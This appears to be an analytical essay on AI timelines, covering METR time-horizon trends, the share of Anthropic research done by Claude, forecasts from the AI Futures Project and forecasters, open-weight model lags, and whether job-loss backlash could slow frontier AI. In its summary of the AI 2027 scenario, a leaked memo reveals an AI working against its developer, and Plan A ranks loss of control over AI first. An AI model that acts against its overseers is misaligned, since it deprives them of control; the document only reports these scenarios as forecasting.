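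In METR's January 2026 revision, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes, with a margin of error from about 3 to 12 hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later and reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes how this result made a forecast from only weeks earlier look too low. The forecast was that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year.

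METR then began to run out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is therefore one of the last reliable measurements from the old tests.

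In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced METR's replacement tasks, which are much longer and more open-ended. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models did worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

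To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster has to choose the horizon *h*\* that AI would need in order to automate research. If the present horizon is *h* and it doubles every *d* months, the wait in months is

*d* × log₂(*h*\*/*h*).

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In the January revision, it doubled about every four months from 2023 onward and every three months from 2024 onward. The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

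| Horizon needed | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | early 2027 | spring 2027 | spring 2028 |
| One year | end of 2027 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Three years | spring 2028 | early 2029 | spring 2031 |

Nobody knows which row is right. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cut the horizon he thought necessary for automating software engineering from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that judgement brings the date forward by about six months. The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough, and gives this as a reason for using other methods as well.

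The columns are better supported. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the trend may not stay steady. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again by 2027 because companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on one form of training and could not do so for much longer.

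Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth may have been easier to achieve, but this matters less for recent measurements, which are all well above 30 minutes.

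A more basic objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. Using scores on other tests, Naam estimated that the best models of September had a horizon of about 27 hours at 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out at about 12 minutes of real work, and 177 times Google's, which works out at about 9 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

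Part of it may come from how the figures were compiled. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff gave the models may have been impossible. Also, neither company is Anthropic, which may be further ahead. Still, METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. The dates in the table are probably too early, because a model that can do a year's worth of tidy tasks might still need a lot of human help in a research lab.

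### How much AI research AI already does

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If that share kept rising in a straight line, it would pass half around February 2027. On an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly and speeds up, it would pass half by October 2026.

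Either date would literally count as the automation of AI research, although Claude did this work under human supervision and Anthropic relied on ratings from its own models to decide who had led each piece of work. People probably handed over the easiest tasks first. If they still choose the goals and catch the mistakes, a rule restricting human researchers would slow the research down.

Research also depends on choosing good experiments, because the computing power to run them is scarce. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave eight open-ended AI research problems to AI models and 24 human experts. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months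 since December 2025.

This is stronger evidence than a tally of who wrote the code, because people often name research taste as the thing AI lacks. However, there were only eight problems, and somebody else had already decided that they were worth solving. METR found that models couldn't design a useful test of AI, which suggests they are weak at deciding what is worth solving. The two results are compatible if AI is good at searching for answers that can be clearly scored but poor at deciding what to look for.

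The date depends most on whether all this help makes progress faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure this. A small METR team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

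METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. The published version also omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check the main conclusion.

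Anthropic read its own test scores more cautiously, arguing in September that Mythos Preview had been a single jump and that later models were improving at the old rate. Both readings could fit the same scores, because one large jump raises the average pace for the whole year. But they imply quite different things about 2027. Progress would return to its old speed after a single jump, whereas a real change of pace would bring another two years' worth of progress in the next twelve months. The scores are not yet precise enough to show which reading is right. Anthropic's index rose from 159.5 for Mythos 5 to 162.0 for Mythos 5.1, and the margin of error on each figure is several points wide.

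The difference also decides whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold. Suppose progress runs at twice the old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times,

just below the required doubling. To reach 2, the overall pace would have to be 2.25 times the old one, which is well inside METR's margin of error. When Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, Mowshowitz objected strongly, citing METR's estimate from a few days before. The decision is defensible on the central figure, but not by much.

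In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic says its indicators lag and would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration. If so, models will probably cross the threshold before anyone announces it.

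### Forecasts for 2027 and 2050

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecast forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. As recently as August, the most bullish of them gave only even odds of this happening before 2029.

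The group has a mixed record. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure later revised to 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The new forecast is earlier mainly because of METR's estimate, so the doubts about evidence that outsiders can't see apply to the forecast too. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from the same assessment, so it isn't independent support.

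The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. That is the right assumption for estimating *T*, because the test is whether a rule would arrive before the date when AI would reach the threshold if there were no rule.

A panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests).

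Much of the gap could come from the word "every". The panel's milestone arrives only when AI has overtaken strong professionals even in the occupation that is hardest to automate, perhaps one that depends on personal trust or on skills that are hard to test. The AI Futures milestone concerns a single occupation, one that AI companies are working especially hard to automate. Someone could consistently expect AI to take over AI research in 2030 and the last office job in 2050.

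The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's assessment and the large advances of the autumn, so some members might give earlier dates now. But definitions and timing can't explain the whole disagreement. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to produce AI that is better than people at everything soon afterwards, even though Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that most people would still be doing their jobs at that point. On this view, the two milestones are only a few years apart. Anyone who accepts 2050 for the broader one must believe either that AI research will take much longer to automate than the project expects, or that automating it will not quickly lead to the broader milestone.

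The panel's answer is useful only as an upper limit on *T*. AI research is a mainly non-physical occupation, so AI must surpass strong researchers by the time it reaches the panel's milestone, and may do so decades earlier. A slowdown may therefore have to begin well before 2050.

### Open-weight models and the value of a pause

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The best of these models are not far behind the leading companies' closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses general test scores to estimate that in early December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to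 seven months in October.

These figures count the gap from the day a closed model goes on sale. Leading companies use their strongest models internally before that, so the gap between the first dangerous model and the first one anyone can download is somewhat longer than they show.

The lag limits what a few companies could achieve by pausing on their own. Suppose the leaders would reach some dangerous level in February 2027 but stop in January. If other developers kept up their pace, those three months behind would reach it in May and those seven months behind in September. The pause would postpone the first dangerous model by between three and seven months, but not the first downloadable one, which would have appeared on the same date anyway.

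The followers might slow down too. They probably learn from the leaders' published methods and train on the output of the leaders' models, and they would lose some of that help. A longer delay would need a rule that also covered the followers, but an American law could not easily bind the Chinese developer of Kimi.

If the present lags hold, they also give rough dates for wide availability. In the first two rows below, that date is the one in the middle column plus the lag. The range for automated research runs from the AI Futures Project's forecast to the slowest extrapolation of METR's time horizon.

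| Capability | Exists inside a company | Anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking at the level of Mythos Preview | by April 2026 | about October or November 2026 |
| Help with known biological weapons (CB-1) | by May 2025, as a precautionary judgement | about August to December 2025, if that judgement was right |
| Help with new biological weapons (CB-2) | after November 2026 | at least three months later |
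| Automation of AI research | 2027 to 2031 | at least three months later |

The dates for downloadable models are the least reliable in the table. Nobody has published an estimate of how far these models lag behind the leading ones in biology, so the second row uses the general and cyber figures from late 2026, and the lag in 2025 may have been different. Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, so other developers may take longer than usual to match it. If AI is speeding up research inside the leading companies, their lead could also grow. A pause by those companies would then gain more time than it would today, provided it began while the automation of research could still be stopped.

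## Judging whether AI research is automated before the wider economy

A slowdown gains much more time if it begins before AI systems do most AI research. Anger over job losses could prompt one that early if AI spreads through ordinary workplaces first. But if developers automate their own research while most office workers still have jobs, voters will have little to be angry about until AI systems already do most of that research.

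People who expect the danger first reason roughly like this:

1. AI companies automate programming, and then AI research, because this helps them build the next model.
2. They can use their best systems internally before releasing them.
3. They face fewer barriers to using AI than other employers do.
4. Automated research speeds up progress enough to produce dangerous capabilities before most employers have reorganised around AI.

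People who expect broad automation first, or at the same time, make a different argument:

1. A researcher's whole job takes a wide range of abilities, not only abstract reasoning.
2. An AI with all those abilities could also do most other jobs.
3. It would earn more in those jobs than in research, so companies would sell it widely.
4. Without more computing power, automated researchers could not speed up AI very much.

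Both sides could be partly right, because AI might do enough research to hasten dangerous capabilities long before it can do all of a researcher's job.

### Jobs and protest in a danger-first scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, a scenario in which dangerous AI capabilities arrive before visible job losses. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, as it works toward superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything.

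| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's AI | Jobs and public reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | It already speeds up work on algorithms by half, and the company releases a cheap version | Turmoil for junior programmers, high pay for people who can manage AI, and a protest by 10,000 people in Washington |
| January to May 2027 | It triples and then quadruples the pace of that work, but stays inside the company | Job losses wait, because employers can't buy the new models |
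| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of its superhuman programmer | Firms almost stop hiring programmers, and 60% of the public disapprove of OpenBrain |
| August and September 2027 | It surpasses every human at AI research and raises the pace about fiftyfold | The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower reveals signs that the AI is working against the company | Massive backlash, with unemployment up one percentage point in a year |
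| Mid-2028, if nobody slows down | Superintelligence is on sale to the public | People lose their jobs, but AI manages the change so well that they are happy to go |

By October 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024. It has also created some new jobs, and economists still disagree about its overall effect. Unemployment has risen by one percentage point, half the rise that Hall expects to set off a backlash. Some members of Congress cite job losses when they call for stopping AI, but the leaked memo starts the backlash, a month after the superhuman researcher first appears.

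The government responds by amending a contract, rather than passing a law, to create a committee that oversees OpenBrain. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect AI. In the other, public pressure and the committee's own fears lead it to vote 6–4 to slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore think public anger could affect the outcome, but in their story a leak makes this possible. In the slower ending, Congress gives displaced workers a few payments like those made during the COVID pandemic.

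The scenario isn't evidence, and its authors call much of it guesswork. It was fairly accurate about the job market in late 2026, when junior hiring was weak and national unemployment was low. But AI progressed more slowly than in the scenario, which could change the order of events as well as their dates. Employers adopt AI at their own speed, so slower research would give them more time to catch up and bring visible job losses closer in time to the automation of AI research.

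### Why developers go first

AI companies seem to be automating their own work ahead of everyone else's. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, while Korinek and colleagues put AI's involvement in all American work at about 1.4% in mid-2026. Both figures are rough and they measure different things, but definitions alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Kokotajlo, interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, said that AI companies were automating their own jobs first and that it would be much better for the world if they automated those jobs last.

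AI companies have good reasons to automate their own research first. An AI company understands its models better than any customer does, and has years of records of its own work to train them on. No licensing board decides who may run an experiment. Mistakes also matter less in research than in, say, surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones.

Researchers' high salaries are another reason to expect AI research to be automated first. Suppose the first AI able to do a professional's whole job costs $200 an hour to run. A lab would save money by using it in place of a researcher who costs $500 an hour, but an insurer would lose money by using it to replace a claims handler who costs $40 an hour. Broad job losses would have to wait for the price to fall, and the automated researchers could meanwhile improve the next model.

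Keeping the best models secret probably matters less. OpenBrain withholds its January 2027 model and releases nothing comparable until July, when competitors' products come close. Anthropic was quicker in 2026 and sold a model of Mythos Preview's class within about two months. Competition may prevent any company from holding back a profitable model for long. A delay of a few months is also short compared with the years many employers may need to reorganise, so the order would be much the same if companies released every model immediately.

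### Whether an AI researcher could do everyone else's job

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) make the best-known case for the opposite order in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They begin with how little economic growth comes from research and development.

American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of this came from capital deepening, which means that workers had more and better equipment. Economists call the part of growth that extra inputs don't explain total factor productivity, and it grew by about 0.8% a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points of that to private R&D. Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for public research, which gives R&D a share of

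(0.2 + 0.2) / 1.9 ≈ 0.21,

or about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

Ordinary labour matters far more to output than R&D does. A 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, which Erdil and Barnett think is probably five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour. A company whose AI could do any job would therefore earn most of its money from ordinary employers. Research is also less attractive commercially than its total benefits would warrant, because much of the gain goes to other firms.

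They also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The others involved tasks such as preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and again found that much of the work needed physical presence or complex use of a computer. They expect that by the time AI can do all this, it will have automated a large share of ordinary jobs, and that the public will have changed its mind about AI as a result.

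This is much better evidence about research in general than about AI research. A medical scientist has to handle toxic materials, but an AI researcher works mostly at a computer. AI researchers must still keep a long project on course, work with other people and judge what is worth doing. METR found that no model could design a useful new test of AI, which suggests that these demands are a real obstacle to automating AI research. An AI that could meet them could probably do a good deal of other office work too.

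AI research and the wider economy needn't be automated at the same time. Suppose one new model could replace both AI researchers and insurance staff. Its developer could start using it for research that week, while an insurer might need years to reorganise around it. The order would then depend on how long adoption takes, which we can't determine from the model's abilities.

Critics also object that Erdil and Barnett focus on full automation. People and AI working together could speed up research considerably before AI can replace anyone, and the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic happened while the company still employed human researchers. Dangerous capabilities could therefore come first even if Erdil and Barnett are right that full automation of research will come late.

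### How far computing power limits automated research

Faster research might still run into a shortage of chips. In a software-only singularity, AI systems doing research find better algorithms, which allow the same chips to run more of these systems, which find still better algorithms. Erdil and Barnett think this is unlikely because research requires experiments, which need computing power. If research needed only researchers' effort, they would consider it about as likely as not.

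A standard economic formula illustrates the problem. Let *A* be the amount of research effort and *C* the computing power for experiments, both set to 1 today. If the two inputs have equal weight, the pace of research is

*pace* = (½*A*^(−*k*) + ½*C*^(−*k*))^(−1/*k*), with *k* = 1/*σ* − 1.

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for workers and equipment in American manufacturing. The table holds computing power fixed and compares that value with *σ* = 1, for which the formula becomes the square root of *A* × *C*.

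| Research effort | Pace if *σ* = 0.7 | Pace if *σ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 3.7 times | 10 times |
| 10,000 times | 4.8 times | 100 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times | Unlimited |

With the manufacturing value of *σ*, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could make research only five times as fast, and the fiftyfold acceleration in *AI 2027* would be impossible without many more chips. If *σ* were 1, that acceleration would be possible without them. Nobody has a good estimate of *σ* for AI research, as Erdil and Barnett admit, and the manufacturing value is a weak substitute. The equal weights are also an assumption, and different weights would change the fivefold limit.

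Choosing better experiments would loosen the limit. Claude Opus 5.5's advantage over human experts in the TasteVal test is a bit like having more than twice as many chips. Developers also keep buying more chips. Erdil and Barnett reply that AI could speed up chip production substantially only if companies used it throughout the supply chain, and probably in much of the wider economy, which would bring broad automation anyway.

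When they wrote, they could point out that partly automating research had produced no dramatic acceleration. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic weakens that argument, but it is consistent with both columns of the table. Even if progress could speed up at most fivefold, five years of progress could still happen in one. That limit might prevent superintelligence from arriving within months, but dangerous capabilities could still arrive well before most employers had adopted AI.

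### Why economic value and danger are separate questions

Erdil and Barnett mostly address where AI's economic value will come from. Even if they are right about that, it doesn't follow that visible job losses will arrive before dangerous AI capabilities.

Suppose the leading companies employ 10,000 AI researchers in the United States and replace all of them with AI. In a labour force of about 172 million, unemployment would rise by

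10,000 / 172,000,000 ≈ 0.006%,

or less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Companies could therefore automate AI research with no visible effect on the labour market. The revenue might be small as well, since a company doesn't sell the research that it does for itself.

Small markets can also attract a lot of effort for other reasons. Governments competing for military power may want AI for cyberattacks, weapons and chip design before they want it for accounting, even if automating accounting would add more to national income. A company may automate its own research because it fears falling behind a competitor, without expecting research to be its most profitable product.

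Erdil and Barnett also use a late milestone, "transformative effects", by which they mean explosive economic growth or very rapid progress in fields such as medicine. They expect several disruptive waves of job loss before then. Those job losses could still come after dangerous capabilities, which in cybersecurity have already arrived first.

The distinction can also support the hope that job losses will slow AI. A model that answers customers' calls and processes insurance claims could put many people out of work without being able to design a weapon or improve itself. If companies sold enough such models while research proved hard to automate, visible job losses could come before the remaining thresholds. That would require fast adoption and fairly slow progress at the frontier, but in late 2026 adoption was modest and frontier progress was very fast.

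### Whether investors will pay for danger without automation

Sterri and Skjelbred give another reason to think job losses might come in time. They argue that frontier models cost so much that investors will stop funding them unless they expect a profit. Companies would therefore have to release products as they go, to show that further investment is worthwhile. If so, rapid automation might come before a model that threatens humanity's survival.

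Investors seem to want proof that customers will pay. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). In November the company sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest stock market debut on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). But Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) linked a sharp fall in technology shares that month partly to doubts about the returns on AI spending.

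But developers can earn and raise this much without putting many people out of work. American unemployment fell over roughly the same period. Customers pay for AI that helps their staff as well as AI that replaces staff, and a developer can build a very large business even if its AI does only a tiny share of the world's work. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, or 0.17% of that. Even if every dollar customers spent on Claude replaced five dollars' worth of human work, that would be less than 1% of the $40 trillion.

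Much of the money also comes from companies with other large businesses. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of combined capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). They can pay for part of this with income from advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud computing, at least for a while.

Investors can also fund companies for profits they expect years later. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a model that infers future growth from what the big spenders seem to believe, then adds up to two productivity booms in 2029 and 2030. The model assumes that the companies' expectations are accurate, which they may not be. But the order of events depends more on the funding than on whether the investment turns out to be profitable. If investors are willing to wait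 until 2029 or 2030 for profits, companies could use their money to automate AI research in 2027 or 2028.

Sterri and Skjelbred's argument would be stronger if the next models cost so much that only very large sales could pay for them. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. In July, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, nine quarters later. If revenue kept growing at 47% a quarter until then, Anthropic would be earning

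$17 billion × 1.47⁹ × 4 ≈ $2.2 trillion a year,

which is over 5% of Kokotajlo's figure for the whole economy. Sales on that scale would probably replace enough work for voters to notice, so job losses and automated research could arrive at about the same time. But growth had already slowed from about 144% the quarter before, and Kokotajlo himself doesn't expect Anthropic's earlier growth to continue. If sales disappointed investors badly enough, they might stop funding frontier models. That would slow AI down too, but not because of anything angry workers had done.

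Companies need profit, so they will probably sell AI widely, but this doesn't guarantee that visible job losses will come before dangerous capabilities. Evidence from 2026 suggests that developers can pay for frontier research while unemployment stays low.

### Mass job loss after a slowdown

Job losses could also come after a slowdown that governments adopt for other reasons. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes one such scenario, Plan A, which it recommends but does not predict. In this scenario, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

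In the scenario, the US government seeks the agreement because it believes it is losing control, not because of unemployment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by one of *AI 2027*'s authors, explains that repeated shocks like the one over Mythos convince the government of this, and that it wants a deal with China so that neither country has to race. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that AI dominates the scenario's 2028 presidential election, partly because the industry has become so large. By then AI companies might be spending more on data centres than the United States spends on its military. Kokotajlo ranks jobs fourth among the five problems the plan should solve, behind loss of control over AI, concentration of power and a third world war, and ahead of bioterrorism.

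Under the agreement, companies keep improving their models at a controlled pace until the mid-2030s, when the models are about as good as the best human experts. The countries then halt further gains in ability, but people can keep making and using more copies. The AIs can soon take most white-collar jobs, and with robots they can do physical work too. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs, according to 80,000 Hours.

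In Astral Codex Ten's account, the government replaces lost wages with a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 per person a year in 2033. The economy grows so fast that countries agree to limit growth to about one doubling a year.

Plan A limits how capable AI becomes much more than how widely people use it, so jobs keep disappearing under it. Kokotajlo thinks that if companies stopped creating new models today, the existing ones would still change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. A slowdown at the frontier would give employers time to adopt existing models, so job losses that would otherwise have come after the next dangerous capability could come before it.

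The 8% figure depends on very optimistic assumptions about government and very strong ones about growth, and Plan A puts the chance of something like its proposal happening at only 5% to 20%. But the figure reveals a difficulty for the alliance Sterri and Skjelbred hope for. They want workers to press governments to freeze AI before it can threaten any more jobs. Plan A would freeze it only after it could do nearly every job, because the plan is mainly meant to prevent superintelligence. Unions and AI safety groups could agree that AI should slow down but want it to stop at very different levels of capability.

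## Estimating how long backlash takes to become law

Several things have to happen before anger over lost work can limit frontier AI:

1. People lose jobs, or fail to find them.
2. They blame AI.
3. They come to care about this more than about most other issues, and demand restrictions.
4. A legislature passes a bill.
5. The rule comes into force.

The first two stages determine *J*, the date of visible job loss. The policy lag covers the rest:

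*L* = time to demand a restriction + time to pass it + time for it to start.

The stages needn't happen in order. In December 2026 Congress already had several frontier AI bills pending, although job loss was not yet visible. Existing bills could shorten the lag considerably if the anger comes later.

### Hall's two-point trigger

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Hall expects backlash once unemployment has risen by two percentage points and the public blames AI. Hall bases the two-point figure on estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. A two-point rise before the 2028 election could therefore lower the Republican candidate's vote share by two points, which Hall notes would have been enough to defeat Donald Trump in 2024. If unemployment rose by five or six points, as it did in the Great Recession, Hall would expect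 Republicans to lose overwhelmingly.

Hall admits to speculating. The estimates come mostly from periods when unemployment rose as the economy shrank, so they may not apply if AI puts people out of work while the economy grows. Hall suspects that voters would be angrier at being shut out of a boom than they are in an ordinary recession, but there is no modern American example of a boom that shut out so many people. The link between the economy and how people vote has also weakened as politics has become more polarised.

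These estimates don't show that two points is a threshold. If the relationship is linear, a half-point rise in unemployment takes half a point off the vote for the president's party, which could also decide a very close election. The estimates also measure how voters punish a president's party, not whether they demand a law. People can vote a government out over unemployment without asking for limits on anything, and the next government can respond with tax cuts or public works.

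Hall also draws on research into why unemployment moves so many votes. The economist George Stigler observed in 1973 that the number of votes a recession shifts is far larger than the number of people who lose their jobs. Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg later offered an explanation they call "mecro-economic voting", in which people judge the national economy more by what happens to others like themselves, such as neighbours and colleagues, than by official statistics. An accountant who keeps her job may still change her vote if several accountants she knows have lost their jobs.

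A simple calculation gives a sense of how far this could spread. Suppose that each voter knows how 20 other workers are doing, and that job losses strike at random. If 1% of workers lose their jobs, the chance that a voter knows at least one of them is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

If 2% lose their jobs, a voter has a 33% chance of knowing someone affected. Real losses would cluster in particular professions and cities, so fewer voters would know anyone affected, but many of those who did would know several people.

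This research weakens the case for a national threshold. If voters respond to what happens in their own circles, a collapse in hiring in one profession could make many people angry while the national unemployment rate barely moved. Hall gives the example of parents whose adult children can't find a first job. Those children may not appear in the unemployment figures.

The trigger also requires the public to blame AI for job losses. Hall points out that nobody can yet measure AI job losses precisely, and wants governments and AI companies to collect better data. But layoff announcements could convince people that AI is to blame well before that data exists.

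### Whether a smaller shock would be enough

Leicht expects a political reaction at a much lower level of job loss. In a 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on technology and policy, he imagined some companies failing or cutting staff, 20,000 people losing their jobs, and news outlets attributing the losses to AI. Politicians in both parties could use the story because it fits complaints about technology billionaires, coastal elites, and chief executives close to the administration. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, thought sudden job losses in one industry or region would be enough, since everybody knows an accountant.

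Leicht also thinks the age of the workers who lose their jobs matters. Voters may have limited sympathy for a 60-year-old steelworker in another state, but many have children who are studying hard to get an office job. Governments also have fewer ways to help a graduate, since they can pay an older worker to retire early but not a 22-year-old.

November 2026 provides a weak test of his example. American employers blamed AI for about 21,000 of the job cuts they announced that month, and this had no obvious effect on the bills in Congress. But the total came out only in December, and the cuts were scattered across many companies. A single employer dismissing 20,000 people in a week would get much more attention.

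The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a reaction. Leicht describes how AI job losses could become a prominent issue, while Hall wants to see concrete demands for punitive laws. Saunders, in *The Backlash That Hasn't Arrived...Yet*, accepts both views: he thinks anger at AI companies is already a force in American politics and culture, but the backlash over lost jobs has not begun. A small shock could therefore start the argument over job losses without producing a demand that Congress has to meet.

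Even strong demand for action can fail to produce a law if nobody knows what to ask for. Leicht argued in an earlier essay that politicians wanted to act on AI job losses but had no workable proposals. Universal basic income is unpopular, and legal barriers to using AI would disadvantage firms against foreign competitors. He expected politicians to fall back on measures they already knew, such as the restrictions on automation that dockworkers have sought at American ports. Familiar measures like these would at least be quick to pass.

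### Worry and priority in the polls

Americans are worried about AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a separate September poll in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

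These answers are weak evidence of how AI ranks against other issues, because respondents didn't have to choose among them. Most people in the AP-NORC poll also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm as highly important. Someone can want the government to protect workers from AI and still vote only on grocery prices.

AI did much worse when pollsters let people name their own top issue. By Hall's reading, at most 1% of respondents named AI in a Fox News poll from April 2026. AI was also missing from Gallup's list of the country's most important problems when McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* predicted that it would be the leading issue of the 2028 election. Both results predate the alarming autumn of 2026, so AI may well rank higher now. The autumn polls don't show whether it does, because they measured agreement with statements about AI, not how many votes it would decide.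 The same is true of a December poll for the publication Transformer, which found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown.

Broad agreement may also shrink once a specific law is proposed. Hall found that Democrats and Republicans give similar answers to vague questions about regulating AI, but that Democrats favour much more intervention when the questions are specific. In state legislatures, Democratic bills on AI and work mostly limited how employers monitor staff or make automated decisions, while Republican bills concentrated on data collection and workforce planning. As of May 2026, Hall had found no state or federal bill that took populist action against mass displacement.

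Democrats won control of the next Congress in the November midterm elections. The result is weak evidence of how voters feel about AI, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and voters had many other complaints. The AP-NORC poll gives some reason to doubt that AI helped either party much. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

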